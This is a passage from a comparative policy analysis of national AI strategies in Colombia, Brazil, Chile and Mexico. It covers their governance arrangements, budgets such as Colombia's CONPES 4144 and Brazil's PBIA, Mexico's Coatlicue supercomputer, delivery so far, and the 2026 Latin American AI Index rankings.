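Mexico abolished its independent data protection authority, INAI, in 2025 and transferred its data protection role to the federal anti-corruption ministry. The ministry can still investigate and fine companies, but it is a less convincing check on other ministries because its head sits in the same cabinet.

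### Is scattered responsibility the problem?

CONPES 4144 begins its diagnosis with weak governance arrangements and the lack of a shared national vision. Comparison with the other three countries does not suggest that the number of bodies involved is to blame. Brazil's SIA would involve more regulators than Colombia's archived bill, and 14 ministries take part in Chile's follow-up. Mexico has the fewest responsible bodies, and they have the least power to compel anyone.

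Nobody in Colombia clearly has the final say on AI policy. The Presidency was supposed to settle that in 2025, and it is a sensible choice because it has authority over ministers. A decree that named a coordinator, gave that person a small staff and required the DNP to publish its six-monthly reports would fix most of the problem without involving Congress. New enforcement powers would still need a statute.

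The arrangements also differ in how well they survive elections. Brazil's and Chile's data protection authorities should last best because laws created them and their directors serve fixed terms and need the Senate's approval. Any president could rewrite the decree behind Brazil's interministerial committee, but a version of the committee has existed since 2018, under presidents as different as Jair Bolsonaro and Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. The next presidential term, which begins in January 2027, will test it again. Chile's Decree 12 hasn't stopped the Kast government from setting its own priorities. *Ministerio de Ciencia fija seis ejes para 2026-2030* (Arriaza, 2026) reports that the science ministry announced six of them in August for 2026 to 2030.

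A legal basis offers only limited protection. Mexico's data protection and telecommunications regulators were autonomous under the constitution until the governing coalition had enough votes to amend it. Colombia's arrangement could fail without such a majority. The DNP will probably outlast any government and can keep collecting reports until 2030, but a president who loses interest in CONPES 4144 can ignore them.

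## How much money there is and what has been delivered

Colombia estimated that its AI policy, CONPES 4144, would cost about 479 billion pesos (US$116 million) from 2025 to 2030. Brazil's plan, the PBIA, totals R$23.03 billion (about US$4 billion) for 2024 to 2028. Brazil's total is about 35 times Colombia's, but more than half of it is credit, and Brazil has four times as many people. Excluding credit, Brazil plans to spend about four times as much per person each year. Chile has no comparable total, and the largest identifiable sum in Mexico is for one supercomputer.

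### Colombia's 479 billion pesos

Two of the policy's six axes take more than nine-tenths of the money.

| Axis | Estimated cost (billion pesos) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data and infrastructure | 284.1 | 59.3% |
| Use and adoption | 157.1 | 32.8% |
| Skills and digital talent | 18.5 | 3.9% |
| Research, development and innovation | 11.2 | 2.3% |
| Risk mitigation | 7.8 | 1.6% |
| Ethics and governance | 0.6 | 0.1% |

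Ethics and governance would get 634 million pesos, roughly US$150,000, over six years. That looks oddly low, because weak governance is the first problem in the policy's diagnosis. The reason may be that much of the work is writing rules and guidelines, which existing officials can do. But the money would not pay for a permanent team to check whether public bodies follow the guidelines.

The two expensive axes cover more than AI. The infrastructure axis includes internet access and the use of the radio spectrum, which the ministry of information technologies would have to handle anyway. Under the use and adoption axis, the sports ministry is to build and maintain an information system that includes AI models, and the commerce ministry is to add AI tools to a certification scheme for "smart" tourist destinations.

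Little of the money seems to be new. CONPES expected all of it to come from the national budget and did not create an AI fund. It told each public body to find its share within its sector's multi-year spending framework, so a ministry that pays for an AI action will usually have to cut or postpone something else. The total is the sum of what each body thought its own actions would cost.

### What is in Brazil's 23 billion reais

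SETAD's *PD&I no contexto do PBIA e Ações em curso para fortalecer IA* (2024), a presentation by the science ministry's digital secretariat, divides Brazil's total by source:

- R$12.72 billion in credit, from the innovation agency Finep, the development bank BNDES and other lenders
- R$5.57 billion in grants from the national science fund, FNDCT
- R$2.90 billion from the annual budget, which the government has to confirm each year
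- R$1.06 billion from private companies
- R$0.43 billion from state-owned companies
- R$0.36 billion from other sources

A R$10 million loan to a factory counts as R$10 million in the plan, although the factory is supposed to repay it. The cost to the public is any interest subsidy plus any loans that aren't repaid, which is normally a small part of the amount lent.

Brazil's plan allocates R$13.79 billion to business innovation, of which R$9.39 billion, or 41% of the whole plan, goes to one programme on AI for the problems of Brazilian industry. Infrastructure and development get R$5.79 billion. Regulation and governance get R$103 million, less than half of one percent. Colombia allocates a larger share, 1.8%, to its governance and risk axes, but that is only about US$2 million, compared with US$18 million in Brazil.

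### The comparison per person

The table below uses exchange rates of about 4,130 pesos and 5.7 reais to the dollar, from mid-February 2025, when Colombia approved its policy. It assumes populations of 53 million for Colombia and 213 million for Brazil. The second row leaves out Brazil's credit and private money, which total R$13.78 billion. Colombia's figure doesn't change in that row because all of its money is supposed to come from the budget.

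| Step | Colombia | Brazil | Brazil as a multiple of Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline total | US$116 million | US$4,040 million | 35 |
| Without credit and private money | US$116 million | US$1,623 million | 14 |
| Per year (six years in Colombia, five in Brazil) | US$19 million | US$325 million | 17 |
| Per person per year | US$0.36 | US$1.52 | 4 |

The result depends on what counts as public money. Without the state companies and the "other" sources, Brazil's figure falls to about US$1.40. If only the R$2.90 billion of ordinary budget money is counted, it falls to 48 cents, not far above Colombia's 36. That count is too strict, because it leaves out the science fund's grants, which are also public money that nobody has to repay.

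Colombia's 36 cents may be an overestimate if ministries counted projects they would have run anyway, and Brazil's figure could be too high for the same reason. Either way, Brazil has a clear lead, and its somewhat higher income per person explains only part of the gap.

### Chile's tax proposal

Only Brazil and Colombia have budgets for their national AI strategies, according to TeleSemana's *ILIA 2026* (2026), which covers the newest Latin American AI Index (ILIA). Chile's 177 actions therefore have no total budget to compare with Colombia's 479 billion pesos. The responsible ministries presumably fund them from their ordinary budgets.

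The Chilean government considered a large tax incentive for technology firms. The science minister's draft of a new AI bill offered them 100% accelerated depreciation, Cooperativa reports. A company that bought servers for 100 million pesos could deduct the full cost from its taxable profits in the first year, instead of over several years. If the servers normally took five years to write off and the tax rate was 25%, the company would save 25 million pesos in tax in the first year, instead of 5 million a year for five years.

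The company pays the same total tax, but later. The treasury therefore loses a lot of revenue in the early years, and some people within the government objected to the proposal because of its effect on public finances. The finance ministry had rejected it by 12 November, T13 reported. The tax break would have helped data-centre operators more than start-ups, because a deduction is worth little to a company with no profits yet.

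### Mexico's supercomputer

Mexico's April plan has no budget of its own either, so the best guide to the country's ambitions is Coatlicue, the public supercomputer. President Claudia Sheinbaum announced the project in November 2025 with a planned investment of 6 billion pesos, according to Vanguardia's *Coatlicue* (2026). That was about US$330 million at the time, nearly three times the cost of Colombia's entire policy.

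Most of that money is probably still unspent. In June 2026, the government planned to start work in August and finish within two years, according to Radio Red's *Arranca proyecto de la supercomputadora “Coatlicue”*. El Sol de México's *Supercomputadora Coatlicue se construirá en instalaciones del IPN* (2026) gives the same cost and construction time. But *Coatlicue ya tiene casa* (Vazquez, 2026) reports that the project was still at the stage of soil studies and permits on 5 October. Officials had arranged to work with the state electricity company and the grid operator on the power supply. A two-year build would now end in late 2028 at the earliest.

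Coatlicue is designed to run at 314 petaflops, or 314 quadrillion calculations per second. Mexico's largest existing machine reaches about two petaflops. The government wants to use Coatlicue to search 41 billion invoices for signs of tax evasion and to improve weather forecasts with more than 76 years of data. The science ministry hopes it will also support university research and Mexican AI models.

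### What the plans have produced so far

Colombia has no public count of completed actions, if the columnist Harold Castilla Devoz was right in August that there was no public progress report. Outsiders can still check individual deadlines. At least nine of the 106 actions were due to finish in 2025. Besides the governance model and the council of experts, they include:

- a strategy for moving AI research into companies
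- a network of data analysts across public bodies
- a campaign to get local governments to use an AI tool that maps informal settlements

Most of these nine actions should be cheap, so a missed deadline would suggest inattention more than a lack of money. The expensive work has later deadlines. MinTIC has until 2027 for the strategy on regional data centres and until 2030 for the national computing strategy, so low spending by the end of 2026 would not by itself show that the policy had failed.

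A count of completed actions is hard to find for Chile too. The country does have a visible product in Latam-GPT, a language model that its national AI centre, CENIA, developed with partners across the region, but the model is only partly a result of Chile's policy. TeleSemana reports that countries in the region lack specific rules on text and data mining, and that the need for agreements with the owners of training data limited the model's scale.

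Brazil has announced far more money, but a total for what it has spent under the PBIA is also hard to find. In the biggest recent step, the government presented a R$2.2 billion package on 20 August 2026, according to Lusa's *Brazil* (2026). The package comes from the plan's existing R$23 billion.

Two projects account for practically all of the money. A supercomputer in the north-eastern state of Rio Grande do Norte will cost about R$1 billion and should start operating in late 2027, with capacity for companies, universities and governments. In Rio de Janeiro, the national research network will build computing infrastructure with the Chinese companies Huawei and iFlytek for R$1.276 billion over five years, which would run past the end of the plan in 2028. The government also announced a "Brazilian Cloud", a public-private partnership to store and process data within the country.

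The government has lowered its ambitions slightly since 2024. In the first version of the PBIA, it promised one of the five most powerful supercomputers in the world, but in its August announcement it promised a place in the top ten for AI processing. The Brazilian machine's 7,200 petaflops would be 23 times Coatlicue's figure, but the two figures are probably not comparable. Manufacturers usually quote AI performance for low-precision arithmetic, which runs much faster than the high-precision arithmetic that weather models tend to need.

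Brazil has 92% of the region's AI processing capacity, TeleSemana reports, while Mexico has about 2% of the graphics processors identified there, according to El Economista's *América Latina quiere desarrollar IA propia* (2026). None of Brazil's capacity comes from the PBIA's new supercomputer, which doesn't exist yet. Brazil's capacity is also small by world standards, since Germany has 29 times as much.

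### What the Latin American AI Index rewards

Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) and the UN's economic commission for Latin America and the Caribbean published the 2026 edition of the Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index (ILIA) on 20 October. It gives each of 20 countries a score out of 100.

| Country | ILIA 2026 score | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Chile | 71.4 | 1 |
| Brazil | 68.4 | 2 |
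| Colombia | 56.8 | 4 |
| Mexico | 52 | 8 |

Mexico's score comes from El Imparcial's *México se posiciona en el octavo lugar de inteligencia artificial* (2026), which attributes the country's middling position to limited research, technical development and professional training.

The index has three dimensions: enabling factors, such as connectivity and computing; research, development and adoption; and governance. The previous edition, *Índice Latinoamericano de Inteligencia Artificial (ILIA) 2025* (Soto, Durán and colleagues, 2026), assessed governance by a country's vision and institutions, its international links and its regulation. A government can probably raise its score on all three governance criteria without changing much in practice, because it can publish a strategy, join an international initiative and adopt rules long before anyone knows whether they work.

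ILIA counts Colombia as one of the two countries with money for their strategies, but CONPES 4144 contains a cost estimate that ministries have to cover from their own budgets. The index may therefore be counting planned money as available, which a measure of delivery should avoid. *Chile lidera por cuarto año índice latinoamericano de IA* (Corvalán, 2026) cites a warning in ILIA's own report that strategies are advancing faster than their funding. Brazil's science fund and credit lines are firmer sources, though its R$2.90 billion of ordinary budget money also needs yearly approval.

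Governance is only one of the index's three dimensions. The other two include things a government can't produce by publishing a document, such as processors, researchers and companies that use AI. Chile ranks first even though its strategy has no budget, so the index doesn't depend on planned spending alone. But Chile compares poorly with European and Asian countries on infrastructure and adoption. Across the region, 27.6% of large companies use AI but only 6.8% of small ones. El Español's *Chile lidera la inteligencia artificial en América Latina* (2026) also highlights this gap.

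Colombia scored one point higher than in 2025, according to *Colombia se mantiene cuarta en adopción de inteligencia artificial en la región* (Salazar Gaitán, 2026). The 2026 edition added a measure of how affordable paid AI tools are and expanded the measures for computing and professional skills. A rise this small could come from these changes in method, so it should not be credited to CONPES 4144.

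Mexico's results elsewhere also depend heavily on what an index measures. El Economista reports that the Centre for International Governance Innovation compared ten middle-income countries and found that Mexico was one of six with activity in every category of AI policy that the OECD records. But Mexico came last for both policy capacity and the spread and development of AI, scoring 34.07 points on the latter to Colombia's 35.33. It came second of the ten on the International Monetary Fund's broader index of economic readiness for AI.
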